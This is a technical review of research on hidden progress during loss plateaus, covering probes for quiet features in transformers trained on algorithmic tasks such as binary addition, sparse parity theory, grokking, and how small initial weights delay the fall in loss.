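Naidu and colleagues looked for hidden progress in transformers that learn textbook algorithms. These algorithms have well-known steps, so a researcher can list the intermediate results a network might need and probe for each one at different stages of training. A feature is quiet if a probe can decode it before the task loss starts to fall, and loud if it becomes decodable only during or after the fall. They found both kinds and showed that fully trained networks rely on some of the quiet features. Their experiments do not show whether the networks already used these features during the plateau.

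### Ten tasks and 18,544 training runs

Each network reads a problem as a row of tokens and writes the answer one token at a time. There were ten tasks:

| Task | What the network must write | Input sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two binary numbers | 8 to 128 bits |
| Multiplication | The product of two binary numbers | 16 and 32 bits |
| Majority of majorities | One bit: the majority among the majorities of four groups of bits | 32 and 64 bits |
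| Maximum subarray | The stretch of a list with the largest sum | 8 to 64 numbers |
| Activity selection | The largest set of activities whose times do not overlap | 8 to 32 activities |
| Breadth-first search | The order in which the search visits the points of a graph, nearest first | 10 and 11 points |
| Depth-first search | The same for a search that follows each path to its end | 10 and 11 points |
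| Shortest path | The shortest route between two points | 10 and 11 points |
| Topological sorting | An order of the points in which every arrow leads forwards | 10 and 11 points |
| Minimum spanning tree | The cheapest set of links that connects all the points | 10 and 11 points |

The loss counted only the answer tokens. No network saw the same example twice, which was feasible because 16-bit addition alone has 2³² possible pairs, about 4.3 billion. If a pair of numbers was in the training set, Naidu and colleagues also kept the reversed pair out of the test set.

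They gave each run a compute budget of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or up to 10¹⁶ for multiplication, which needed more to reach 100% accuracy. At each budget, they tried a grid of model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates and kept the network with the lowest loss on 1,000 held-out problems. Each task took 1,316 to 3,565 runs, with 18,544 in total across all tasks.

Naidu and colleagues found the abrupt drop in three settings. When the model and the dataset could both grow with the budget, the best loss at each budget dropped abruptly on six tasks: addition, multiplication, majority of majorities, maximum subarray, activity selection and breadth-first search. Each point on such a curve is a different network at the end of its own training run, so a flat stretch means that a somewhat larger budget would have made little difference, not that the loss stalled during training. When they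 fixed the model size and increased only the amount of data, more of the graph tasks showed a distinct drop. They also found abrupt drops within single training runs, which are the most relevant to what happens during a plateau.

Problem size can matter too. For maximum subarray, the abrupt drop appeared only with lists of more than 16 numbers. The curve for addition had the same shape at every length but moved to larger budgets as the numbers got longer.

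### What the probes looked for

Addition is the easiest case to follow. The network writes the sum starting from the smallest place, as people do on paper. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the two input bits in place i, $z_i$ the bit of the sum, and $c_i$ the carry into the next place. Then

$$x_i + y_i + c_{i-1} = z_i + 2c_i$$

with $c_0 = 0$. For 6 + 7 = 13, the network reads 011+111= and must write 1011, with the smallest place first in each number:

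| Place | $x_i$ | $y_i$ | Carry in | Sum bit $z_i$ | Carry out $c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |

Once the network has written the second bit of the answer, it needs the carry $c_2$ and the input bits $x_3$ and $y_3$ to get the third bit right. Naidu and colleagues probed the activations at that position for the carry and for $x_3$, which they call the first operand, but did not track $y_3$.

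For multiplication, they probed for the carries from adding the last partial product to the sum of the others. For breadth-first search, they looked for the queue (the points found but not yet explored) and the adjacency list (the neighbours of the current point). For activity selection, they looked for the start time for each finish time.

The two features for maximum subarray were whether the previous number was negative and a running maximum, which is the largest sum of any stretch that ends at the current number. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the running maximum is 3, −2, 4, 3, 5. The highest value, 5, is the sum of the stretch 4, −1, 2, which is the answer. No features were defined for majority of majorities, so the probes cover only five of the six tasks with a clear drop, plus depth-first search.

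They trained a separate probe for every feature, layer and token position on 10,000 problems that the network had not seen in training, then tested it on another 1,000. At each position they reported the layer whose probe had the lowest training loss. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure on networks with random weights. The largest networks had 512 activations per position, so 10,000 examples is enough to keep overfitting small, and the light penalty on the probes' weights made them less likely to miss a faint feature.

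### Which features came early

The quiet features included the carry in both addition and multiplication, the queue in breadth-first search, and the sign of the previous number in maximum subarray. The loud features included the first operand in addition, the adjacency list, the running maximum and the start times. Naidu and colleagues found quiet features both across networks trained with different budgets and across successive checkpoints of single runs.

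A feature rarely became decodable at all token positions at once. For addition, multiplication and maximum subarray, the early positions came first. This makes sense for addition, because the first carry depends on only two bits, while later ones can depend on all the bits before them. In breadth-first search, the later positions came first. One likely reason is that the queue gets easier to predict as the search goes on. It is always empty at the end, and before that, a probe can rule out every point the network has already output. A probe on an untrained network could also use some of these regularities, so the baseline is essential here.

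Features do not always appear in the order of the algorithm's steps. A textbook breadth-first search builds its queue from the adjacency lists, but the queue was a quiet feature and the adjacency list a loud one. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, made this mismatch one of its main findings and reported that some features seemed to emerge at the same time as features that depend on them. The mismatch is hard to interpret because a probe can beat its baseline on the queue by using partial information, well before the network could reconstruct the whole queue.

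Surprisingly, probe loss rose again for many quiet features after the task loss had dropped. The first version of the paper described these features as disappearing. The final version notes that their probe loss stayed below the random baseline, so they became harder to decode but did not vanish. Naidu and colleagues suggest that networks with the highest budgets may learn alternative representations, but did not investigate this. A network might, for example, store the carry in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly, or combine it with the next input bits sooner. The rise appears in curves that compare separately trained networks, so it doesn't show that any single network formed a feature and then lost it.

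Features in language models can also change while performance stays about the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) scores how much each feature affects a model's behaviour at three points in training. Performance was similar after 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and the two checkpoints shared many important features, but many others mattered at only one checkpoint.

### How much does an early carry show?

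It is tempting to conclude that a network with a decodable carry has learned to carry. This doesn't follow, because of a shortcut in the format of the task. By the time the network needs $c_i$, it has the correct $z_i$ in front of it, since that is the token it is currently reading. Rearranging the equation for addition gives

$$x_i + y_i - z_i = 2c_i - c_{i-1}$$

The quantity $x_i + y_i - z_i$ is 1 or 2 if the carry $c_i$ is 1, and 0 or −1 if $c_i$ is 0, so the carry is 1 exactly when this quantity is above 0.5. Because this test is linear in the three bits, a linear probe can compute the carry by itself if the network has merely copied $x_i$ and $y_i$ to the current position. Neither the network nor the probe needs to follow a chain of carries from the start of the sum.

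Partial copying would even lower the probe's loss gradually. In the middle of a long sum, a probe with no information about the carry has a loss of 0.693. The lowest possible loss is 0.562 if the probe can read $z_i$, 0.347 if it can also read $x_i$, and zero if it can also read $y_i$. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones accounts for what $z_i$ reveals, because even an untrained network has that token at the current position, but the comparison doesn't account for copying, which a network has to learn.

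The network makes progress when it learns to fetch the right two bits from earlier in the sequence while the loss is flat, but this is a smaller step than computing a carry. A simple check would be to probe for $x_i$ and $y_i$ at the same checkpoints. If they become decodable at the same time as the carry, copying could explain the whole result. Another check would be to feed the network a wrong $z_i$ where $x_i$ and $y_i$ differ, which would flip a carry computed by the shortcut but not one computed from the earlier places.

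Harder test problems alone would not settle this. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which also fits a new carry probe at every checkpoint, includes sums with long chains of carries and sums whose digits misleadingly suggest a carry. These are good controls in many settings, but the shortcut is correct for every sum as long as the network reads correct answer bits.

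The sign of the previous number is the other quiet feature listed above that looks like plain copying. A network can make it decodable just by moving information from one token to the next. Many tasks require this, so a decodable sign is weak evidence that the network has started learning this particular algorithm.

Averaging the task loss over the whole answer can also obscure early progress, because the quiet features often appeared at the early positions first. A 16-bit sum has 17 answer bits and an end marker. If the model is guessing every bit, learning one of them perfectly lowers the average loss by only about 6%, which would still count as a plateau under a 10% rule. Some early carries may therefore have been improving predictions of the bits that depend on them without noticeably lowering the average loss.

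Networks do learn arithmetic one position at a time. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit decimal numbers. The networks learned the first and last digits of the answer before the middle ones, so a network with middling accuracy had fully solved some positions while still failing on others. In Gopalani and Hu's experiments with decimal addition in reverse order, the partial solution during the plateau was the final carry. Ruling out this explanation for quiet features would require comparing each probe curve with the loss on the specific bit the feature helps produce.

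### Erasing the features

To test whether the networks use these features, Naidu and colleagues erased each one by moving the activations to the nearest point where its probe was undecided. They did this at every position, each time at the layer of the chosen probe, and compared the result with the average of 32 erasures of random directions. The last column below is the difference between the two:

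| Task | Erased feature | Normal accuracy (%) | Feature erased (%) | Random direction erased (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 100 | 58.8 | 100 | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | 100 | 49.6 | 100 | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 100 | 24.9 | 100 | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | First operand | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |
| Addition, 32 bits | First operand | 100 | 7.0 | 99.7 | −92.7 |
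| Addition, 64 bits | First operand | 100 | 93.6 | 100 | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 76.8 | 56.4 | 76.7 | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | First operand | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.05 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Sign of previous number | 96 | 90 | 94 | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 99.7 | 54.6 | 98.2 | −43.6 |

The carry results are good evidence that the finished networks use something along the carry direction. Random directions are a weak control, and the table's result for erasing the first operand in 16-bit addition is a better one. That erasure did no damage, so erasing a probe's direction does not by itself break these networks.

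Erasing the carry seems to have a larger effect on longer numbers mostly because an answer counts as correct only if every bit is right. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 58.8% on 17-bit answers would mean that about 97% of individual bits were right, compared with about 98% for both the 32-bit and 64-bit sums. Erasure therefore did roughly the same damage per bit at all three lengths.

These figures also show that erasure left most of the carry information intact. In 16-bit addition, it raised the loss to 0.031 per token, or about 0.56 for a whole answer. Guessing a single bit gives a loss of 0.693, and guessing all 16 carries would give about 11. The networks must also have been getting the carry from somewhere else. The bits $x_i$, $y_i$ and $z_i$ are still available at their own positions, so a later layer could use them to recompute the carry. Naidu and colleagues describe individual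 quiet features as "causally necessary for task performance", which seems too strong, since a network can lose such a direction and still get 59% of its sums right.

The results for the first operand are harder to interpret. Erasing it had no effect at 16 bits, a severe effect at 32 and a small one at 64. This looks more like a difference between individual networks than an effect of length. Some networks may depend on one copy of the bit, while others can retrieve it again. Each row seems to come from a single network. Naidu and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every difference except the two near zero, but they got these values by resampling, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the networks.

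The first operand is listed among the loud features but also appears in a table of what happens when quiet features are erased. Naidu and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely reason is that they chose features for the table mainly by type. They ablated only yes/no features, and the table includes all three of these (the carry, the first operand and the sign of the previous number) for every task in which they probed for them. The only other entry is the queue, which is a list of yes/no values. A feature can also be quiet in one task or at some positions and loud elsewhere, and the extended version's plots of single runs include the first operand among the quiet features. The large drop for 32-bit addition shouldn't count as evidence about quiet features unless the first operand formed early in that network.

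A more important limitation is that the ablations came after the abrupt drop, as the networks' accuracy of up to 100% before erasure shows. Ablations measured by accuracy could hardly have come earlier, because a network that is still guessing has no accuracy to lose. They therefore show what networks use at the end of training. Naidu and colleagues go further and say the quiet features are causally related to the eventual drop in loss. That may well be true, but a feature could form early, go unused through the plateau, and be replaced by a different version that the finished network relies on. The rise in probe loss after the drop is some evidence for this possibility.

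### Testing for use at every checkpoint

An internal state's role can reverse during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave language models an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands someone a drink, with the last name left out. The right answer is Mary, but early in training the models tend to favor John, the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second "John" with those from a similar sentence and measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. In a model with 160 million parameters, this raised the difference from −0.75 to +0.20 at an early checkpoint but lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training. The original state was therefore harmful at first and essential later, and ablating only the finished model would have given the wrong idea of its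 earlier role. The model's overall loss was falling throughout this period, so this isn't a plateau, but testing only the finished model could also mislead researchers about features that form during one.

For binary addition, a researcher could take two sums with the same next input bits but different carries. At each checkpoint, they would copy the carry component of the activations from one sum to the other and measure how the network's scores for the next bit change. This would work during a plateau, because scores can shift slightly even when accuracy is at chance. The researcher would have to measure sums whose next two input bits are equal separately from sums where they differ. Changing the carry from 0 to 1 should shift the scores towards 1 if the bits are equal and towards 0 if they differ, so the effects would cancel out in an average over all sums, even in a network that adds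 perfectly.

Satariyan and colleagues ran this kind of test on trained multiplication networks. They matched pairs of problems so that the digit products in one column had almost the same sum but the carry into it was different, then copied the activations at a single position from one problem to the other. For one middle column of their best network, copying after the third of six layers changed the answer to the digit implied by the new carry in 46% of cases, and copying after the fifth did so in 84%. This is stronger evidence than erasure provides, because the test predicts which wrong answer the network will give. However, it cannot fully separate the carry from the column's total including the carry, because the two change together in matched pairs. They suggest tracking the carry during training to see whether it forms before the network solves the difficult columns, which would be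 close to a test for quiet features.

Current results fit three explanations, and a test at each checkpoint would show which is right. If copying the carry has no effect until the loss falls, the feature was idle during the plateau, and the loss falls when the rest of the network starts to use it. If copying the carry has a small effect in the right direction throughout the plateau, the network was already using it, but too weakly to lower the loss noticeably. An effect confined to the early bits of the answer would suggest the averaging problem.

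Even this test would not show whether the early feature helps cause the drop. Dahiya and Blondin partly addressed this question by transplanting a component, with its mature weights, into an early checkpoint. In three models, this produced between 35% and 68% of the improvement seen by the end of training. In a similar experiment for addition, a researcher could put the carry-producing weights from late in the plateau into an earlier checkpoint, continue training, and see whether the loss falls sooner. A researcher could also erase the carry direction at every step of the plateau and see whether the drop comes later, although the network might store the carry elsewhere.

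It would also help to know what creates a quiet feature while the loss is barely moving. In the maximum subarray task, the sign of the previous number becomes decodable at input positions, where the network's predictions don't count towards the training loss. Either later positions use this feature, or it is a side effect of weights that are useful at other positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers a way to investigate such cases by splitting the gradient into three components and estimating how far each one moves a feature towards its final form at every update. The estimate assumes plain gradient descent, but Naidu and colleagues trained with a version of Adam, so it would need some adaptation to apply to their networks.

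## Why learning part of a parity rule leaves the loss flat

A network can learn a correct intermediate result without lowering its loss, because in some tasks that result doesn't help predict the answer until the network has all the other pieces too. The simplest such task is sparse parity, and theorists have worked out in some detail how a network can make progress on it while the loss stays flat.

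### A rule with no partial credit

The input is a list of n random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of them, and the network has to find out which:

$$y = \prod_{i\in S} x_i$$

With n = 50 and k = 3, the hidden set S is one of 19,600 possibilities.

If a predictor ignores a relevant coordinate $x_j$, flipping $x_j$ flips the label but not the prediction. Both values of $x_j$ are equally likely whatever the other inputs are, so the predictor is right exactly half the time, and its cross-entropy can't fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A network that relies on only two of the three relevant coordinates therefore does no better than one that relies on none.

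Finding S takes a lot of computation but little data. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so after 20 examples the expected number of wrong sets left is about 0.02. In the statistical query model, a learner sees only noisy averages over the data, and it needs on the order of $n^k$ of them to find S. Gradient descent with imprecise gradients has the same limit. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can come within logarithmic factors of this limit.

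Learning half the rule doesn't necessarily make the rest easier. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped network that computes the parity of all n inputs. From a particular half-learned state, there is a path that lowers the loss, but any such path has order at least n/2, which roughly means that the loss falls in proportion to the distance moved raised to that power. With n = 20, a move of 0.1 would change the loss by something like 0.1¹⁰.

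### What the first gradient contains

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains how ordinary training overcomes this obstacle. The argument about partial knowledge applies to predictors that ignore a relevant coordinate, but a newly initialised neuron usually takes every coordinate as input. Its gradient can therefore differ slightly between relevant and irrelevant coordinates.

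Their warm-up example is a single ReLU unit, ŷ = relu(w·x), with every weight equal to 1. The loss is −yŷ, which rewards outputs that agree with the label. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[\textstyle\sum_j x_j > 0\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where the last factor is 1 if most of the inputs are positive and 0 otherwise. If $x_i$ is relevant, it appears twice in the product $y x_i$ and cancels, leaving k − 1 coordinates. If it is irrelevant, the product has k + 1.

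Take n = 5 and k = 2, with y = x₁x₂. Sixteen of the 32 possible inputs have a positive majority.

- For the relevant coordinate x₁, the product $y x_1$ is just x₂. Among the 16 inputs, x₂ is +1 in 11 cases and −1 in 5, so g₁ = (11 − 5)/32 = 3/16.
- For the irrelevant coordinate x₃, the product is x₁x₂x₃. It is +1 in 7 cases and −1 in 9, so g₃ = (7 − 9)/32 = −1/16.

These numbers are half of 3/8 and −1/8, the Fourier coefficients of the majority function at degrees 1 and 3. Each coefficient is the average of the product of the function and a chosen set of its inputs. Barak and colleagues define the Fourier gap as the difference in size between the coefficients for relevant and irrelevant coordinates.

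With exact gradients and a step size of 0.01, the expected gradient stays the same for the first 177 steps. By then, the two relevant weights have grown to about 1.33 and the other three have shrunk to about 0.89. The unit still can't compute the parity by itself, but the sizes of its weights distinguish the relevant coordinates from the others.

The gap shrinks quickly as the problem grows. For n = 51 and k = 4, the same formula gives terms with magnitudes of about 0.0011 for relevant coordinates and 0.00007 for irrelevant ones. Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the average, so the noise over N examples is about 0.71/√N. This noise falls to the size of the relevant term after roughly 380,000 examples, compared with 14 in the five-coordinate problem. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $n^{k-1}$.

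### From a gradient gap to a solved task

The paper's main theorem covers even k and sufficiently large odd n. If a ReLU network has one hidden layer of r units, with r at least of order $2^k k\log(k/\epsilon)$, and is trained on batches of order $n^k\log(n/\epsilon)$ examples, its expected loss falls to ε within on the order of $k^3r^2n/\epsilon^2$ steps.

Unlike normal training, the proof uses batches so large that the correct coordinates stand out after a single step. It then freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights. The theorem shows that the first gradient contains enough information to identify the correct coordinates, but it doesn't describe a slow build-up over many small batches during a plateau.

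It also assumes that every initial weight is a random sign, and this choice can determine whether training succeeds. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) studies parities of nearly all the coordinates. Training can reach perfect accuracy when the initial weights are random signs, but gradient descent with limited precision fails when they are Gaussian, at least with the correlation loss.

For the slow build-up, Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler model that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum reads its own block of the input, and each block contains one relevant coordinate. If all weights start at 1, the irrelevant ones have an expected gradient of zero and stay there. The relevant ones all follow

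$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}, \qquad \text{so } v \text{ reaches } b \text{ at time } \frac{1-b^{2-k}}{k-2}$$

With k = 4 and blocks of 100 coordinates, v takes 75% of the total training time to double. The error rate stays above 49% for the first 96% of training, until v reaches 5, and falls to zero in the remaining 4%. Growth speeds up because each relevant weight's gradient is the product of the other relevant weights.

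The error rate stays flat during what the paper calls a loss plateau, but this model's training loss, −v⁴, falls from −1 to −625. The theorem is therefore open to the objection about metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues raised for language models. The objection applies less to the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, because their loss curves also plateau.

The same paper tests whether an early layer can learn a useful piece of the rule when that piece alone doesn't help predict the label. Each hidden layer in the test networks could only multiply inputs in pairs, so a four-way parity needed two layers. The first layer has an expected gradient of zero if it is trained alone. When all the layers were trained together, every network learned the parity within 20,000 steps, across ten random seeds for each setting. Even before the later layers work properly, they can pass back a signal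 that the labels alone would not give.

### Hidden progress or lucky guessing?

A network could in principle stay on a plateau because it is searching at random until it finds the answer. Barak and colleagues tested this on a wide range of networks, including ordinary ones with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and some with a single unusual neuron. They used 10, 20 or 30 coordinates, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. For the 15 main architectures, in every combination of these settings, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates. Transformers and the narrowest networks needed batches of at least 16.

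Several results count against random search:

- A random search is most likely to succeed at its first guess, but in a million runs the authors saw no successes near the start.
- Runs from the same initial weights took similar times even when they trained on different random examples.
- Very wide networks did not give the speed-up expected from many parallel searches. The authors tried up to three million hidden units, and the training time levelled off.

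Networks also learned the rule when the researchers flipped 49% of the labels at random. This rules out the networks solving a system of equations, which works for parity only if the labels are clean.

To follow the progress directly, Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

$$\rho_t = \max_i \lvert w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}\rvert$$

A weight with a consistent gradient β moves about βt after t steps, while noise moves it only in proportion to √t, so the steady movement eventually exceeds the noise even if β is tiny. The measure rose during the plateau and was clearly distinguishable from the same quantity in training on noise. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

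This is good evidence against aimless wandering. The plots of individual weights show which coordinates are growing, though ρ does not. ρ is also a measure of weights, and Naidu and colleagues point out that such measures do not show a network computing interpretable intermediate results.

The evidence on width is more mixed than the original experiments suggest. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) found in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that wider networks need fewer examples when the training set is limited. They describe width as a parallel search for "lottery ticket" neurons, whose initial weights happen to suit the task. The two accounts are compatible if chance determines which neurons start with a useful gradient and training then amplifies them.

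Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, make this trade-off more exact. They measure a hidden layer's effective width, R, which counts the different functions its neurons provide, so duplicates add nothing. For an idealised learner that sees N fresh examples, under some further assumptions, the parity becomes detectable when

$$N R \approx n^{k-1}$$

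up to logarithmic factors. Halving the variety of the neurons doubles the data needed. A network that already knows S needs only about k neurons, so discovering the rule can take a much richer representation than storing it. Their experiments with k = 3 agreed with the predicted $n^2$ scaling, but they used only 5 to 11 coordinates and an upper estimate of R.

### Two subnetworks compete when the data repeat

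These results mostly concern training on fresh examples. Parity can also produce grokking when the training set is fixed. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden ReLU units on 1,000 examples of a parity with n = 40 and k = 3.

To find the neurons responsible, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights until removing any more would change a prediction. After held-out accuracy jumped to 100%, this left only 6 or 8 neurons in each of five runs. For most of training, the weights of these neurons were about as large as those of the others. Shortly before the jump, they grew rapidly while the rest of the network shrank and lost its influence.

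The paper suggests that each surviving neuron detects one pattern in the three relevant signs. There are eight such patterns, and the paper also constructs a solution with six neurons. The counts fit this idea but don't prove it, and a four-neuron solution exists that none of the runs reached. The paper's size measure also combines all 40 of a neuron's incoming weights, so it could easily hide early growth in the three relevant ones.

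Repeating data can shorten a plateau. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers on parities of half the input bits. With training limited to 10,000 steps, using a larger number of distinct examples sometimes lowered the final accuracy. Accuracy on the training set was also low, so the networks had learned more slowly rather than simply overfitting.

### Giving credit for partial answers

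If parity is hard to learn because the loss gives no credit for learning part of the rule, a training signal that gives such credit should help. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, with n = 100 and k = 6. They trained a large "teacher" network, which improved abruptly between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps, and then trained small "student" networks to copy its outputs.

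Each student learned from one intermediate checkpoint for a million steps, then from the finished teacher. Only the checkpoint from the middle of the jump, at 10.2 million steps, enabled a student to reach 100% accuracy. Its imperfect outputs were correlated with each of the six relevant coordinates separately, which helped the student identify them. The checkpoint from the start of the jump, at 9.7 million steps, didn't help because its outputs did not yet convey enough of whatever its weights had gained.

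A more direct method is to also train the network on the intermediate products. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), a transformer multiplies the relevant coordinates two at a time and is corrected after each step. The gradient that identifies each correct pair is then of order 1/n², however large k is. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers parities in which k grows in proportion to n. No iterative method with a polynomial number of samples and queries does meaningfully better than chance on these without intermediate supervision, but a transformer supervised in stages can learn to give the answer almost perfectly.

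### What this means for binary addition

Parity also occurs inside addition. Each bit of a binary sum is

$$z_i = x_i \oplus y_i \oplus c_{i-1}$$

where ⊕ means addition modulo 2. This is a three-way parity of the two input bits and the incoming carry. If a network has the carry exactly right but doesn't have the two input bits, $z_i$ is still a fair coin toss and the loss stays at ln 2. Adding one of the two input bits doesn't help either.

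The opposite case is different because a carry isn't always equally likely to be 0 or 1. A carry leaves a place if both input bits are 1, or if exactly one is 1 and a carry came in. The probability of a carry is therefore 1/4 after the first place, and 1/4 plus half the previous probability after each later place. The table shows the lowest possible loss on one answer bit, calculated as an illustration rather than measured in an experiment.

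| Place | Chance of a carry in | Carry known, input bits unknown | Input bits known, carry unknown | Input bits and previous answer bit known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0.347 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0.693 | 0.662 | 0.519 |
| 4 | 7/16 | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.552 |
| Far along | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.562 |

How much the loss falls therefore depends on what the network learns first. Learning the carry first doesn't lower the loss, except at the last place, where the answer bit is the carry itself. Learning to fetch both input bits first lowers the loss slightly at the early places, and lowers it more if the network also uses the answer bit it has just written, which gives partial information about the carry.

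This fits the finding that the carry in binary addition was a quiet feature, while the next input bit became decodable only when the loss fell. The calculation shows that learning the carry early need not lower the loss, but it does not show that this kept the loss flat in those experiments.

### Tasks that do give partial credit

On most natural tasks, unlike parity, a model can lower its loss by learning part of the pattern. In text, the previous word alone helps to predict the next one, and longer context improves the prediction. Panigrahi and colleagues found that language models trained on Wikipedia and books gradually learned features that depend on longer context.

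Knowing only some of the signs in a parity can still help predict the label if the signs are biased toward one value. Suppose the label is the product of three independent signs, each +1 with probability 0.9. Someone who knows only one sign can predict the label with 82% accuracy, because the product of the other two is usually +1.

Other rules can be learned in steps. Paren's review describes the "staircase" property, where simpler relationships in the data lead up to the complicated one. For example, a network can learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ by finding x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, had transformers compute the parity of the first bit, the first two bits and so on. Networks could get the short strings right while still failing on longer ones, so partial success would lower the average loss.

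Similar tasks can also differ in whether partial learning raises accuracy. Merrill and colleagues compared modular addition with modular division in a grokking experiment. Before the jump, held-out accuracy was near zero for division but well above chance for addition. Accuracy on addition matched the share of held-out sums that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling the result from the training set.

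In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a general measure of the difference, called the "globality degree". It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with overall token counts, gives useful information about the label. They trained transformers to predict whether two points in a graph were connected. On random graphs, accuracy passed 80% after about 2,000 steps, probably because well-connected points are easy to spot. A harder version required distinguishing one loop of 2n points from two loops of n, where any n − 1 links look the same in both cases. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn this within 100,000 steps once n reached 7.

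A lack of partial credit can't explain every sudden drop in loss, though. In a majority vote, each bit gives some information about the result. With five bits, each one matches the majority 69% of the time. Yet Naidu and colleagues found that loss fell abruptly as the compute budget grew on tasks including majority-of-majorities. Some plateaus must have another cause, such as initial weights so small that a useful feature barely affects the output.

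## How small initial weights let features form before the output changes

A loss can also stay flat even when partial learning would improve the network's predictions. If the output is a product of several weights and they all start near zero, the output stays near zero for a long time. Meanwhile, the weights can turn towards useful directions with almost no effect on the loss.

### A product of two small numbers

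The simplest example has one input x and two weights:

$$f(x) = a\,b\,x$$

Suppose the target is y = x and the average of x² is 1. The squared-error loss is then L = ½(1 − ab)². With very small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab)$$

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other, so two tiny weights both move slowly. If they start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

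$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{e^{2t}}{e^{2t} - 1 + 1/u_0}$$

Starting from a = b = 0.01 gives these values:

| Time | a and b | Product ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0007 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.479 | 0.230 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.688 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.002 |

The loss stays within 10% of its initial value until about t = 3.1, and by t = 5.0 it has fallen by 90%. Each weight grows about 22-fold during the plateau.

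The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point. The gradient is zero there, but the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs. Small weights alone are not enough to cause the plateau, because with a single weight, f(x) = wx, starting at zero, the loss falls by 10% within 0.05 units of time.

Making both starting weights ten times smaller delays the drop by about 2.3 units of time, but the drop itself is just as fast. The delay is much longer in deeper networks. With three equal weights that start at 0.01, the output takes about 100 units of time to get halfway to its target, compared with 4.6 for two. Researchers can therefore test whether small weights cause a particular plateau by shrinking the initial weights and checking whether the plateau gets longer.

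This example explains a plateau, but no feature forms during it. The hidden activation, bx, is always proportional to x. Training changes only its size, so a probe could recover the target perfectly at step 0.

### Adding a direction

To let the network learn a direction, replace b with a vector w, so that f(x) = a w·x. Let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance 1, and let the target be β·x, where β has length 1. Call the component of w along β p, and the remainder w⊥. While the output is near zero,

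$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} \approx a, \qquad \frac{dw_\perp}{dt} \approx 0$$

The useful component p grows exponentially while the rest of w hardly moves, so w turns towards β. In the table below, a and p start at 0.0001 and w⊥ has length 0.001. This makes p one tenth the length of w⊥, which is roughly what we would expect if w started in a random direction with 100 inputs.

| Time | a and p | Cosine of the angle between w and β | Fall in loss |
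|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.59 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.998 | 0.04% |
| 8 | 0.29 | 1.000 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.000 | 97% |

A linear probe that predicts β·x from the hidden activation would have an R² equal to the squared cosine. This R² would rise from 0.01 to 0.995 by t = 5, while the loss barely changed. The activation would still be tiny then, so a heavily regularised probe could miss the feature.

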